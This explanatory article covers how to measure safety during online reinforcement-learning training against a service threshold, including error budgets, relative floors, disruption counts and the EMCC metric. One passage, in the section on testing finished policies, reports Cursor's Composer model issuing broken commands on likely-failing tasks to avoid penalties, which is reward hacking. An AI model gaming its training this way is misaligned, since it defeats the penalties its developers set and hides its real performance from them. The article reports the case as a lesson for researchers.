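# Measuring the safety of online reinforcement-learning training when performance must stay above a service threshold

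## Why a system that learns in live use can fail its users

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers mostly train such systems in a simulator, where errors affect no users. Some train them on the live service instead, where the system picks the video quality of a real call or the machine that handles a real search query, and an error means poor service for someone. An operator who allows this usually has in mind a *service threshold*, the lowest measured performance they will accept. Measuring the safety of such training means working out how much of the service fell below that threshold during training, in what pattern, and how likely another training run would be to go badly.

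### The vocabulary, with a load balancer as the example

A large web service keeps copies of its data on several machines, and a program called a load balancer decides which machine answers each request. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) treats that decision as a learning problem. The learning program, or *agent*, observes a *state*, which consists of the queue length at each machine and a record of the machines that have already received the request. It then takes an *action* by choosing a machine and a time limit. If the machine doesn't answer within that limit, the load balancer sends a duplicate of the request to another machine.

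After each action, the system receives a *reward*, a number indicating how good the result was. For the load balancer, the reward is −(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)Mᵢ, the time since the previous decision multiplied by the number of unfinished requests, with a minus sign to penalize waiting. If three requests are pending for two seconds, the reward is −6. Over a day, these penalties add up to the total time that requests spent in the system, which the operator wants to keep small.

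A *policy* is the rule by which a learning system chooses an action in each situation. For example, "send every request to the shortest queue" is a policy. In current systems the policy is often a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts the network so that better actions become more probable. Better actions are those that lead to a higher *return*, the sum of all future rewards, usually with later ones counted for less. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, write the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

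Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that future rewards are added up because an action affects both the immediate reward and every state the system visits afterwards. Much of the harm in live training comes through those later states.

An agent starts out not knowing how good its actions are, and the direct way to find out is to try them. *Exploration* means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them, while *exploitation* means taking the action that looks best so far. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual ways of mixing the two. The simplest, epsilon-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Optimistic methods rate each action at the top of its plausible range, so actions with little data get tried.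 Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. All of these methods sometimes pick bad actions, and a new agent does so often. The *learning curve*, a graph of performance against training time, therefore tends to start low and climb, with dips along the way.

### Why not train somewhere else?

*Online training* means learning from the system's own actions while it is in live use. Training in a simulator, by contrast, does not expose users to the system's mistakes as it learns. Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, then deployed it with no further learning. This worked because the simulator was accurate and the task changed little from race to race.

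Another option is to train a policy from logs. Every running service already has an *incumbent policy*, the trusted policy in service, and a record of its past decisions. In *Mowgli*, Agarwal, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for video calls from such records alone, after operators told them that disruption to users' calls ruled out live training. Their policy outperformed the incumbent. But logs hold no feedback on decisions that the incumbent never made. Agarwal and colleagues therefore penalized any action that the logs did not cover in a similar situation, which is prudent but also keeps the new policy fairly close to what the incumbent had already tried.

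One argument for training on the live system is that simulators can be badly misleading. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) ran a public website that streamed live television and randomly assigned each viewing session to one of several programs for choosing picture quality. One of them, Pensieve, had been trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and had beaten simpler programs in earlier tests. On the open internet, it stalled about as often as an old rule based on how much video the player holds in reserve, and its picture was worse. Yan and colleagues also built their own program using a neural network that predicts how long each piece of video will take to arrive. With a network trained on data from the site, the program stalled less than the old rule and had a better picture. With one trained in a network emulator, it performed far worse in real use than every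 other program in the trial. The neural network learned from recorded outcomes and needed no exploration, so the experiment is better evidence for training on real data than for live trial and error.

Conditions also change. Hamadanian and colleagues found that request traffic in a large web company's production cluster could shift smoothly, abruptly or with no visible pattern. Such shifts can make a load balancer's good policy harmful. For example, sending duplicates of slow requests cuts waiting times when traffic is light but overloads the machines when it is heavy. Mao and colleagues argue that no offline training can cover every such change, and that a policy trained on a mixture of conditions will perform worse than one fitted to current conditions. But an agent that adapts to new conditions has to explore again, so poor service is a recurring risk.

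The evidence is less one-sided on how often a system needs to be retrained. Yan and colleagues retrained their network every day, and in August 2019 they compared it with versions frozen between February and May. They detected no difference. But the comparison was weak, because each version had only 106 to 131 days of video, and they estimated that even a year of video per version would not reveal a 20% improvement in stalling. They could have missed a moderate benefit, though probably not a large one.

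By 2026 at least one company, Cursor, was training a language model on live use at scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, the model in its AI coding tool. Cursor serves a version of the model to users, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it, and can release the next version about five hours after starting the cycle. Cursor trains on real users because programmers are harder to simulate than programming. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a model that suggests code as the user types and that, according to Cursor, handled over 400 million requests a day.

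### What one bad choice leaves behind

When requests wait in queues, one bad exploratory action can delay many users, so counting bad actions does not measure the harm from exploration. Suppose a machine is busy 90% of the time, and the load balancer, while exploring, sends it a request that takes ten seconds, when a faster machine would have needed less than two. The slow machine has only a tenth of a second to spare each second, so it needs a hundred seconds to work off the extra ten. Other users whose requests join the queue in that time wait longer than they otherwise would. At 99% busy, the recovery takes a thousand seconds. At full load, the queue never recovers unless the policy sends work elsewhere.

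Early in training, a policy may keep making choices like those that caused the first backlog before that backlog has cleared. Mao and colleagues warn that an agent can build up a backlog it will never clear. In their trial without safeguards, the queues grew without bound early in training.

The backlog also impairs learning. An agent that can observe only overloaded machines learns little about how to run healthy ones, and good actions taken during a backlog still earn poor rewards. *RAPID* (2023), a system that learns to divide cloud computing resources between urgent and deferrable work, faces a similar problem. A random allocation can badly delay the urgent work, and the system must then hold back the deferrable work until the backlog clears, which postpones further exploration. Even a one-step change in the allocation can worsen delays by orders of magnitude. RAPID therefore limits how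 far an exploratory choice may stray from the one that currently looks best.

### What a test of the finished policy leaves out

A test run after training does not measure how well a learning system served its users during training. The usual test freezes the final policy and measures only that policy's performance. This is reasonable for a system trained in a simulator, because nobody depended on the earlier policies. In online training, the earlier policies served users, each in whatever state the previous ones had left the system. Two runs could end with the same policy, and so the same test results, even though one served its users well throughout and the other failed them for hours.

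Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) concluded in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a measure of safety during training should count all of the agent's experience, not only its behaviour in separate tests.

Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's Composer model at one stage learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded cases with broken commands and so never penalised them. Cursor corrected the process, and a test of today's Composer would not reveal that this had happened. Cursor also tests each version before release, which does protect users, but test suites are simulations, and they simulate users less accurately than anything else.

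*Regret* is a theoretical measure that covers the whole run. It is the expected total reward of the best policy minus the learner's expected total reward over the same period. Gazi and colleagues point out that an algorithm with a good guarantee on regret may still perform very poorly early on, when it has little data. A long period of good service later can keep the total reward high, but it doesn't help the people who came first. Some of them may leave before the service improves. In the health applications that Gazi and colleagues study, a person who receives badly timed prompts may delete the app.

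### The name of the problem

Researchers in AI safety call this problem *safe exploration*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed it as a practical research problem, on the grounds that common exploration methods do nothing to avoid dangerous situations and that a bad action may put an agent in a state it cannot leave. The backlog that never clears is one such state. A later review, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), defines safe exploration as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm caused by an algorithm's learning process.

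Ray and colleagues expected the problem to grow as training moved from simulators into the real world, and Cursor's practice supports this in at least one industry. They also objected to judging safety by whether the return stays above a minimum, because that mixes up how well a system does its job with whether it does any harm. The objection is strong for a factory robot, whose arm can assemble parts quickly and still hit somebody. It is weaker for a load balancer, where a late answer is itself the harm, but it still partly applies because the total reward can look acceptable while a minority of requests wait far too long. Setting a threshold on the service users receive, separate from the reward used for training, partly addresses the objection.

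When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), the software accompanying that work, it described quantifying the problem as the first step. Quantifying it is harder than it sounds, even with very few numbers.

### Two training runs

In an invented example, an operator trains a load balancer online for twelve hours and records, for each hour, the percentage of requests answered within a time limit the operator has set. The service threshold is 90%. Here are two possible runs.

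| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 70 | 78 | 85 | 92 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Run B | 91 | 88 | 91 | 89 | 92 | 88 | 92 | 93 | 89 | 93 | 94 | 94 |

Run A averages 91.4 and run B averages 91.2, both just above the threshold. If a thousand requests arrive every hour, run A answers 1,030 of its 12,000 requests late and run B answers 1,060 late, which is nearly the same number. A test of the final policy would favour run A, which scores 97 to run B's 94.

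Users would easily tell the two runs apart. In run A, three in ten requests came back late in the first hour, and 670 of the run's 1,030 late answers came in the first three hours. From the fourth hour on, the service stayed above the threshold of 90 and kept improving. Run B never had an hour as bad as any of those three, but it kept falling below the threshold as late as the ninth hour, and an operator would have had little reason to believe that any given drop would be the last.

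## What the service threshold applies to

Whether run A spent its first three hours below the threshold depends on how the operator defined the threshold and measured performance. The operator counted answers that arrived within a time limit, combined all users' requests, calculated performance once per hour and set the threshold at 90%. If n requests arrive in an hour and g of them are answered in time, the hour's performance is 100g/n, and the hour is below the threshold when that figure is under 90. Changing any of these choices can turn a failed hour into a passed one, even if the service stays the same.

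### The quantity, the users and the window

*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook on reliability, defines the standard names that engineers who run large web services use for these choices. A *service level indicator* is a carefully defined measure of some aspect of the service, such as the share of requests answered in time. A *service level objective* is a target for that indicator, such as "at least 90%". A *service level agreement* is a contract with users that sets consequences, such as a rebate, for missing the objective. The load balancer's threshold is an objective for each hour, and it would become part of an agreement only if the operator promised it to customers.

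A service can meet a target for its average response time while many users wait much longer. Google describes a service in which a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests take twenty times as long. If the others all took exactly 50 milliseconds, the average would be 97.5, which would meet a target of 100 even though one request in twenty took a full second. A percentile target is harder to meet while many users wait. The 90th percentile of waiting time is the wait that 90% of requests do not exceed, so the load balancer's threshold is a limit on that percentile. In All Things Distributed's *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007), Amazon engineers explain that they set targets at the 99.9th percentile because customers with long histories can need more processing, and a target for the mean or median would overlook them.

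Pooling all users can hide a group that gets no service at all. In run A's fourth hour, 92% of requests were on time and 80 were late. If all 80 came from one customer who sent no others, that customer had a total outage even though the hour met the threshold. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, describe a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. A worldwide average would have made that failure look smaller. Separate thresholds for each group reveal such cases, but the figures for small groups are noisy. If a customer sends five requests, one late answer lowers their on-time rate to 80%.

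The measurement window matters for the same reason. With steady traffic, an hour at 92% could contain ten minutes at 52% and fifty at 100%. Where performance is measured also matters. Google's *Implementing SLOs* points out that a server's log omits requests that never reached the server, while a measurement in the user's browser comes closer to what the user experienced.

The threshold could apply to the policy instead of the hour. A policy's *expected performance* is its average over many repetitions of the same conditions, whereas *observed performance* is what users actually got. Suppose each of an hour's thousand requests has a 91% chance of a timely answer, independently of the rest. The policy's expected performance is above the 90% threshold, but about one hour in eight would fall below it by chance. Real requests share queues, so late answers cluster and the hourly figure varies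 more.

Theoretical work often constrains expected performance. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023), for example, describes a requirement that, with high probability, the deployed policies' cumulative expected performance never falls below the incumbent's during training. This is useful for judging a learning method, but an operator needs observed performance, which the two runs record, to find out what users experienced.

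### The error budget

Google advises against requiring a service to meet its objective all the time. According to Google, change is the main source of outages, so an operator who allows no failures can't improve the service. This advice is even more relevant to a learning system, because it changes continually. The operator can instead set an *error budget*, which is the amount of below-threshold service permitted in a stated period.

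Suppose the operator wants 99% of the hours in a 30-day month to reach the threshold, which is 90% of the requests in each hour. The month has 720 hours, so the remaining 1% is 7.2 hours, the same allowance that Google's *Availability Table* gives for 99% availability. Because each hour gets a single figure, at most seven hours can fall below the threshold. Run A's first three hours would use 42% of the 7.2-hour allowance.

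Google usually counts requests instead of hours, because a worldwide service is nearly always working somewhere. In Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them. An hourly budget treats a bad hour at four in the morning the same as one at noon, whereas a request budget is used up faster when more requests fail. But over a long period, a request budget doesn't reflect how the failures cluster. If the operator required only that 90% of the 12,000 requests in each twelve-hour run be on time, both runs would stay within the budget of 1,200 late answers.

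When a service uses up its error budget, Google typically halts new releases while engineers make the system more stable. The equivalent for a learning system is to stop exploring and return to the incumbent policy. For this to work, the operator has to decide in advance who can stop training and what would allow it to resume.

### Fixed and relative floors

A service threshold can be a *fixed* floor, such as 90%, or a *relative* floor, such as no more than two percentage points below what the incumbent policy would have achieved in the same conditions. Research on *conservative exploration*, which studies learners that must not do much worse than a trusted policy, uses both kinds. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the baseline can be a set value or the performance of an existing strategy.

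The fixed and relative floors differ most when demand surges. Suppose traffic triples and the incumbent would answer only 70% of requests on time. A learner that answers 75% on time fails the fixed floor of 90% but passes the relative one. On a quiet night when the incumbent would answer 99% on time, a learner at 91% passes the fixed floor but fails the relative one. Users get worse service during the surge, but learning makes service worse only on the quiet night.

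Google counts network and data-centre failures against the error budget that governs releases, reasoning that everyone shares responsibility for keeping the service up. The same rule would count surges against a learner's error budget. This may seem unfair, but it would curb exploration when the machines have least room for mistakes. However, a policy that never explores during surges may not learn to handle them.

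Another solution is to limit the guarantee to a stated load. The Amazon engineers give the example of a service guaranteeing a response within 300 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests, as long as the load peaks at no more than 500 requests per second. Load must be measured by arriving requests. If the operator measured it by queue length, the threshold could stop applying because the learner's own mistakes had filled the queues.

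A relative floor is harder to measure because nobody observes how the incumbent would have handled the learner's requests. In practice, an operator can estimate this by running both at once. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes this method for software changes. Engineers apply the change to one part of the service, the "canary", and compare it with the rest, the "control". An operator could similarly give the learner a tenth of the traffic and the incumbent the rest. But if they share machines, a backlog caused by the learner also delays the incumbent's requests, and the comparison understates the harm. The backlog is an example of actions influencing the system's state, which *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies as the difference between reinforcement learning and simpler problems that researchers already understood well.

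The operator must also decide when to check a relative floor. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) considers a manager who checks every few days. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the learner to meet the floor in every episode, which is a complete run through the task.

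A relative floor also permits poor service when the incumbent is poor. If the incumbent is much better than users need, the floor may rule out exploration that nobody would notice. Google similarly warns against basing a target on current performance, because this can commit a team to a level that takes heroic effort to maintain. An operator who can measure against both floors should use the fixed one to record poor service and the relative one to estimate how much of it came from learning.

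### Safety as a separate cost

Many researchers express safety requirements through a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost cₜ at each step, separate from the reward rₜ, and a limit d chosen by a person. In the form that Ray and colleagues used for their experiments, the aim is to

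maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where E means the expected value and T is the last step.

The error budget fits this form if the cost is 1 for every hour below the threshold and 0 otherwise, the costs are added up over a 720-hour month, and d is 7.2. The match is imperfect because the constraint limits an expected value. A policy that caused no bad hours in nine months out of ten and 72 in the tenth would average 7.2 a month and satisfy it. Ray and colleagues also mention limiting the probability of a high total, which could exclude such a policy.

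The constraint also applies to policies, so a learner can break it many times before it finds a policy that complies. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the framework alone provides no way to explore safely or to judge whether exploration was safe. They therefore measured the safety of training separately, using the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons against subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever service is poor. First, a designer cannot check before training which penalty size gives the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not require safety during training. They add that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which reducing the cost further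 brings no useful benefit. A constraint sets this point at d, while a fixed penalty keeps rewarding reductions below it.

*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) goes further and calls it a category error to trade a service level objective against other terms in a reward. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) nevertheless does this for one of its two limits. It trained a system to divide a mobile network's capacity among services such as virtual-reality gaming, with one limit on average delay over a long period and another on delay at each step. It built the long-period limit into the reward, as a penalty that rises steeply near the limit, and enforced the per-step limit by overriding actions likely to break it. The system cut average delay by up to 83% and violations of the per-step limit by up to 93% compared with the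 alternatives tested. A penalty can evidently be part of a useful design, but these reductions don't guarantee that delay stays under either limit.

### Can a floor on performance measure safety?

Ray and colleagues object to a floor on return because it mixes up task performance with harm. They take safety to mean avoiding hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, so they also reject definitions of safety that require return to improve steadily or to vary little. They expect separate safety costs to be reusable across tasks. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another.

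When a late answer is itself the harm, as with the load balancer, the share of late answers is a safety cost in Ray and colleagues' sense. Requiring a minimum share of timely answers therefore sets a limit on that cost. A video call that freezes is similar.

The objection is strongest where one dangerous act barely changes the average. Ray and colleagues' own examples include a system that gives false answers about medical emergencies, and a high overall accuracy would not make those answers safe. Google compares two faults in a contacts app, one that sometimes stops profile pictures from loading and one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. It would fix the first while the app kept running, but would consider taking the whole service down for the second. A performance floor would count that shutdown as the worst possible failure, even though it is the safe choice.

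Google engineers writing for USENIX, a computing association, say that some of the company's products now need "error budgets of zero" for losses such as privacy breaches and lost data. If a learner could cause such losses, its operator needs a separate constraint for each kind, in addition to the service threshold. The operator also needs permission to let performance fall below the threshold when that is the only way to prevent such a loss.

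### When the threshold cannot be observed in time

A load balancer must choose a machine for each request before it knows whether the answer will be late, and the hourly percentage is available even later. The learner therefore needs a *proxy*, a quantity it can observe now that predicts the one that matters, such as queue length. If a machine finishes ten requests a second and the time limit is two seconds, a new request behind more than twenty others will probably be late, so the operator can use a queue of twenty as a *proxy threshold*.

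That number is correct only while the machine's processing rate stays the same. If it slows to five requests a second, the twentieth request in the queue waits four seconds, but the proxy still indicates acceptable performance. If the queue has a maximum size, as in the model that Nagib and colleagues use, its length also stops showing how severe the overload is once the queue is full.

Nagib and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict the delay each possible capacity allocation would cause. When the learner's choice seems likely to exceed the delay limit, the system substitutes the closest allocation predicted to be safe. This method uses more information than queue length alone, but its protection depends on predictions that may be wrong in conditions unlike the training data.

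Even an accurate measurement can mislead if it is old. Khilji and colleagues simulated a simple controller that adds or removes machines when their load crosses a threshold. It worked with delays of up to two seconds, but when measurements were ten seconds old, it swung between the minimum and maximum number of machines, and load repeatedly rose to about three times capacity. After an initial adjustment, a controller that ignored small deviations and waited five minutes before removing machines stayed near its target despite the ten-second delay. A delayed proxy can therefore still be useful, but the controller has to allow for the delay.

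A wrong measurement can do more damage, because an automatic system will act on it consistently. The USENIX article describes a Google program that reduces the share of computing resources given to a service that seems not to need them. In 2021 the program received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new share below what the service was using. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning about the pending cut, which caused a significant outage when it took effect.

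An operator can guard against this by acting on the proxy, judging safety by the real indicator once it is available, and investigating when the two disagree. The real indicator also needs checking, because it only approximates what users experience. Google compared daily support tickets with daily use of the error budget and found that the two generally rose together. On one day, however, users sent 40 tickets while the service used none of its error budget.

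## Disruptions: counting the periods below the threshold

A *disruption* is an unbroken period in which measured performance is below the service threshold. With hourly figures, it starts with the first hour below 90% and ends when performance returns to 90% or above. Run A has one disruption, which lasts for its first three hours. Run B has four one-hour disruptions, in hours 2, 4, 6 and 9.

The *count* is the number of disruptions in a run, and the *frequency* is the count divided by the length of the run. The *mean length* is the average duration of a disruption, and the *longest length* is the duration of the longest one. Run A has one disruption in twelve hours, while run B has one every three hours on average. But run A's longest disruption lasts three hours, and run B's lasts one hour. An operator comparing counts will prefer run A, while one comparing longest lengths will prefer run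 B.

### Where one incident ends and the next begins

Near the threshold, chance alone can produce several disruptions. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a policy's expected performance stays at exactly that level, with a thousand independent requests an hour. Nearly half the hours will fall below the threshold, and a twelve-hour run will have about 3.2 disruptions on average. At an expected 91%, the average drops to 1.3. It is also 1.3 at 88%, because nearly every hour is below the threshold and these hours join into one long disruption. A low count can therefore mean either that service was almost always acceptable or that it almost never was.

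One remedy is to count only periods that last at least a *minimum length*. *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia* lists the durations of 6,010 periods in which people wearing glucose sensors had blood sugar below 70 mg/dL. Of these, 1,368 lasted less than 15 minutes, so a 15-minute minimum would cut the count by 23%. It would discard only about 6% of the low readings, because each short period contains few of them.

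A minimum length doesn't help when a good reading interrupts a long disruption. To handle this, the operator can count a disruption as over only when performance reaches a *recovery level* above the threshold, or stays acceptable for a set *recovery time*. *Definition of availability for radiocommunication circuits in the mobile-satellite service* (2006), from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, treats a circuit as interrupted after ten consecutive bad seconds and as restored after ten consecutive good ones. It back-dates both changes to the start of the ten seconds, so waiting for confirmation doesn't distort the measured length. A study of diabetes treatment, *Continuous glucose monitoring demonstrates low risk of clinically significant hypoglycemia*, combines all these rules. An event starts when blood sugar stays below 54 mg/dL for 15 minutes and ends when it stays at or above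 70 for 15 minutes.

Such rules merge neighbouring disruptions, and the better hours between them, into a single *incident*. They change the picture of the two runs considerably.

| Rule | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 90 only | 3 hours | four of 1 hour |
| Minimum length of two hours | 3 hours | none |
| Recovery level of 93 | 4 hours | 6 hours and 1 hour |
| Recovery time of two hours | 3 hours | 5 hours and 1 hour |

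Either recovery rule makes run B's longest incident longer than run A's, reversing the earlier ranking. The five-hour incident contains only three hours below the threshold, so its length overstates how long users had poor service, but it does reflect how long the operator had to wait for the service to settle. Applying a two-hour minimum before merging removes every disruption in run B, whereas merging first leaves the five-hour incident. Merging first is safer, because otherwise a service that alternated between good and bad hours all day would have no recorded disruptions.

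*Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems* (2024) applied similar rules to a robot arm that was learning to sort coloured objects by watching a person. Rimawi and colleagues tracked the share of the last five objects that the robot had sorted by itself, then switched off the lights that helped its camera. The disruption started when the share reached zero. To count as recovered, the robot had to get back to 0.40, its lowest share during the earlier steady period, and stay there for at least 34 objects. Of 82 measurements, 23 were below 0.40. The 34-object requirement guards against declaring recovery too early, but the starting rule is too lax for a service threshold. A fall to 0.20 during the steady period would not have started a disruption, and would have lowered the threshold to 0.20.

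Operators need similar rules for live alerts. Two monitoring-software manuals, Prometheus' *Alerting rules* and Grafana's *Alert rule evaluation*, describe a waiting period before an alert fires and another that keeps it active after the condition clears. These settings prevent "flapping", in which an alert repeatedly stops and restarts. But an alert with a ten-minute wait starts ten minutes late and misses any shorter disruption, so operators should count disruptions from the performance record, not the alert log.

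### When to count and when to look at the longest

The number of disruptions matters most when each one does the same harm however short it is, as when every disruption might wake an engineer or force users to restart their work. The length of the longest disruption matters more when harm builds up while performance stays below the threshold. For example, a queue may clear between four separate hours below the threshold but keep growing through three consecutive ones.

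Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, found such a build-up in a simulated drone. A supervisor temporarily took control from the drone's learned policy, which relied on a memory of earlier observations. The researchers compared each interrupted flight with an uninterrupted one that had the same starting conditions and random traffic, and counted the pairs in which only the interrupted flight failed. With 20 interrupted steps split into four segments, this happened in about 30% of pairs. It rose to 37% with two segments and 48% with one. With three ten-step segments it was about 35%, lower than with a single 20-step segment, even though the interruptions totalled 30 steps. The same total interruption can therefore do more harm when it comes all at once. The percentages don't carry over to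 a load balancer, because the drone's policy lost control of its actions, which is different from serving users badly.

Mean length can fall even when service gets worse. If run A had two further disruptions of one hour each, its mean length would fall from three hours to 1.7. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports a mean length as "time to safety", the number of training rounds a learner needs to get back within its cost limit. It also reports a "violation frequency", which is actually the share of rounds over the limit, counted only after the first 30% of training. Leaving out the early rounds is reasonable for checking whether an algorithm settles down, but in the twelve-hour example they include all of run A's hours below the threshold, so run A would have a violation frequency of zero.

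With a rolling window, the operator doesn't have to decide where an incident ends. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines PeakRisk as the highest share of violations in any window of a set length, normally 1,000 steps. With a three-hour window, run A's peak is 100% and run B's is 67%. With a five-hour window, both are 60%. A bad period still shows up in this measure if one good hour interrupts it, but the operator has to choose the window length. The paper also measures violations in the first 1,000 steps after each change of conditions separately from those 3,000 to 5,000 steps later. This distinguishes a learner whose performance drops temporarily when traffic shifts from one that never adapts.

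### EMCC: the longest streak as a measure of exploration

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) introduces *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), a measure for comparing algorithms by their longest unsafe streak. A cost step is one on which the agent breaks the safety rule. EMCC applies to training that consists of many separate attempts at a task, called *trajectories*. A *rollout* is the batch of trajectories that an algorithm collects between updates to its policy.

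The calculation starts with the longest unbroken streak of cost steps in each trajectory, divided by the trajectory's length. The highest of these fractions in a rollout D is the rollout's score:

MCC(D) = max over trajectories τ in D of (longest streak in τ ÷ length of τ).

If a rollout has ten trajectories of 50 steps, and the longest streak of cost steps in any of them is 20, the rollout's score is 20/50, or 0.4. EMCC is the average score over many rollouts. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training, so that low scores late in training don't offset high scores at the start. In the worst-case version, they average only the highest-scoring rollouts, such as the top tenth, which is a form of conditional value at risk.

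An operator could apply the idea to the two runs by splitting each into three four-hour trajectories. Run A would score 0.75, 0 and 0, and run B would score 0.25 on each. These scores show both that run A started badly and that run B did not improve.

Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms, averaging results over three random seeds for each. TRPO-Lag and CPO learn only from the latest rollout, while SAC-Lag, SAC-LB and WCSAC also reuse older experience. The tests included Circle2D, a new set of four simple tasks in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but incurs a cost for each step inside a forbidden zone around it. The best permitted position lies in a corridor on the far side, and the harder levels add other openings where an agent can get stuck. The tests also included three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym: circling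 within boundaries, reaching a goal past hazards, and hopping under a speed limit.

EMCC and the cost rate (average cost per step) sometimes gave sharply different results. The table gives the worst-case EMCC for the last third of training.

| Task and cost limit | Algorithm | Late EMCC | Cost rate | Final policy's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D level 3, limit 5 | TRPO-Lag | 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.00 |
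| | CPO | 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.28 |
| | WCSAC | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| | SAC-LB | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Circling task, limit 25 | TRPO-Lag | 0.58 | 0.17 | 74.73 |
| | SAC-Lag | 0.21 | 0.33 | 182.4 |

On Circle2D level 3, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but WCSAC's worst streaks late in training were two and a half times as long as CPO's, so Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. On the circling task, SAC-Lag broke the rule almost twice as often as TRPO-Lag, but in much shorter streaks. EMCC therefore adds information that the cost rate lacks.

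However, EMCC is a poor guide to safety when used alone. TRPO-Lag had the lowest late EMCC on Circle2D level 3 because it had learned to go straight through the forbidden zone. Its final policy spent nine steps there in each attempt. In a 50-step trajectory, one nine-step crossing scores only 0.18, even though it breaks the cost limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues recognise this pattern and recommend reading EMCC together with the curve of costs during training.

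The comparison between algorithms also inflates the scores of TRPO-Lag and CPO, because each of their scores is the maximum over 10 or 20 trajectories, while a rollout for the other three algorithms contains only one. If one trajectory in ten had a long streak, a batch of ten would contain at least one such trajectory 65% of the time. This makes the low scores of TRPO-Lag and CPO on Circle2D more convincing, but part of TRPO-Lag's high score on the circling task may come from the larger batch.

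Another difficulty is that dividing by trajectory length can give a lower score to a trajectory with more unsafe steps. Nine unsafe steps out of ten score 0.9, while a hundred out of two hundred score 0.5. The division is useful on the hopping task, where attempts can end early and a short attempt may have a low total cost despite being unsafe almost throughout. For a live service, though, the operator should also report the longest disruption in minutes or hours.

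### Do brief violations teach more than long ones?

Eckel and colleagues argue that short violations are less harmful and more informative than long ones. An agent that repeatedly touches the edge of a forbidden zone should learn where the edge is, while one that wanders through the middle learns little about it. They support this with a drawing of two trajectories whose longest streaks of cost steps are three and eight. They did not test the claim by varying the length of violations while holding the algorithm and the total number of violations constant.

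Their results give the claim little support. On Circle2D level 3, the two algorithms with the shortest late streaks ended over the cost limit, while SAC-LB and WCSAC had much longer streaks and ended within it. This doesn't refute the claim, because the algorithms differ in many other ways and there were only three seeds.

The idea that the boundary itself is informative has better support. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) studies how a system can infer forbidden states from examples of safe behaviour, and proves that it can be certain a state is forbidden only if that state is within one step of a safe one. This result shows where the information lies, but because the examples contain no violations, it doesn't show whether a learner must break the rule to get it.

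A learner can often approach the boundary from the safe side. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), the agent considers states that it already predicts to be safe and that could reveal more safe states nearby, then visits the one whose safety value is most uncertain. This relies on safety changing gradually from one state to the next. A load balancer could similarly measure delays at queues of 15 and 18 requests before trying 20, though a sudden slowdown would make its predictions unreliable.

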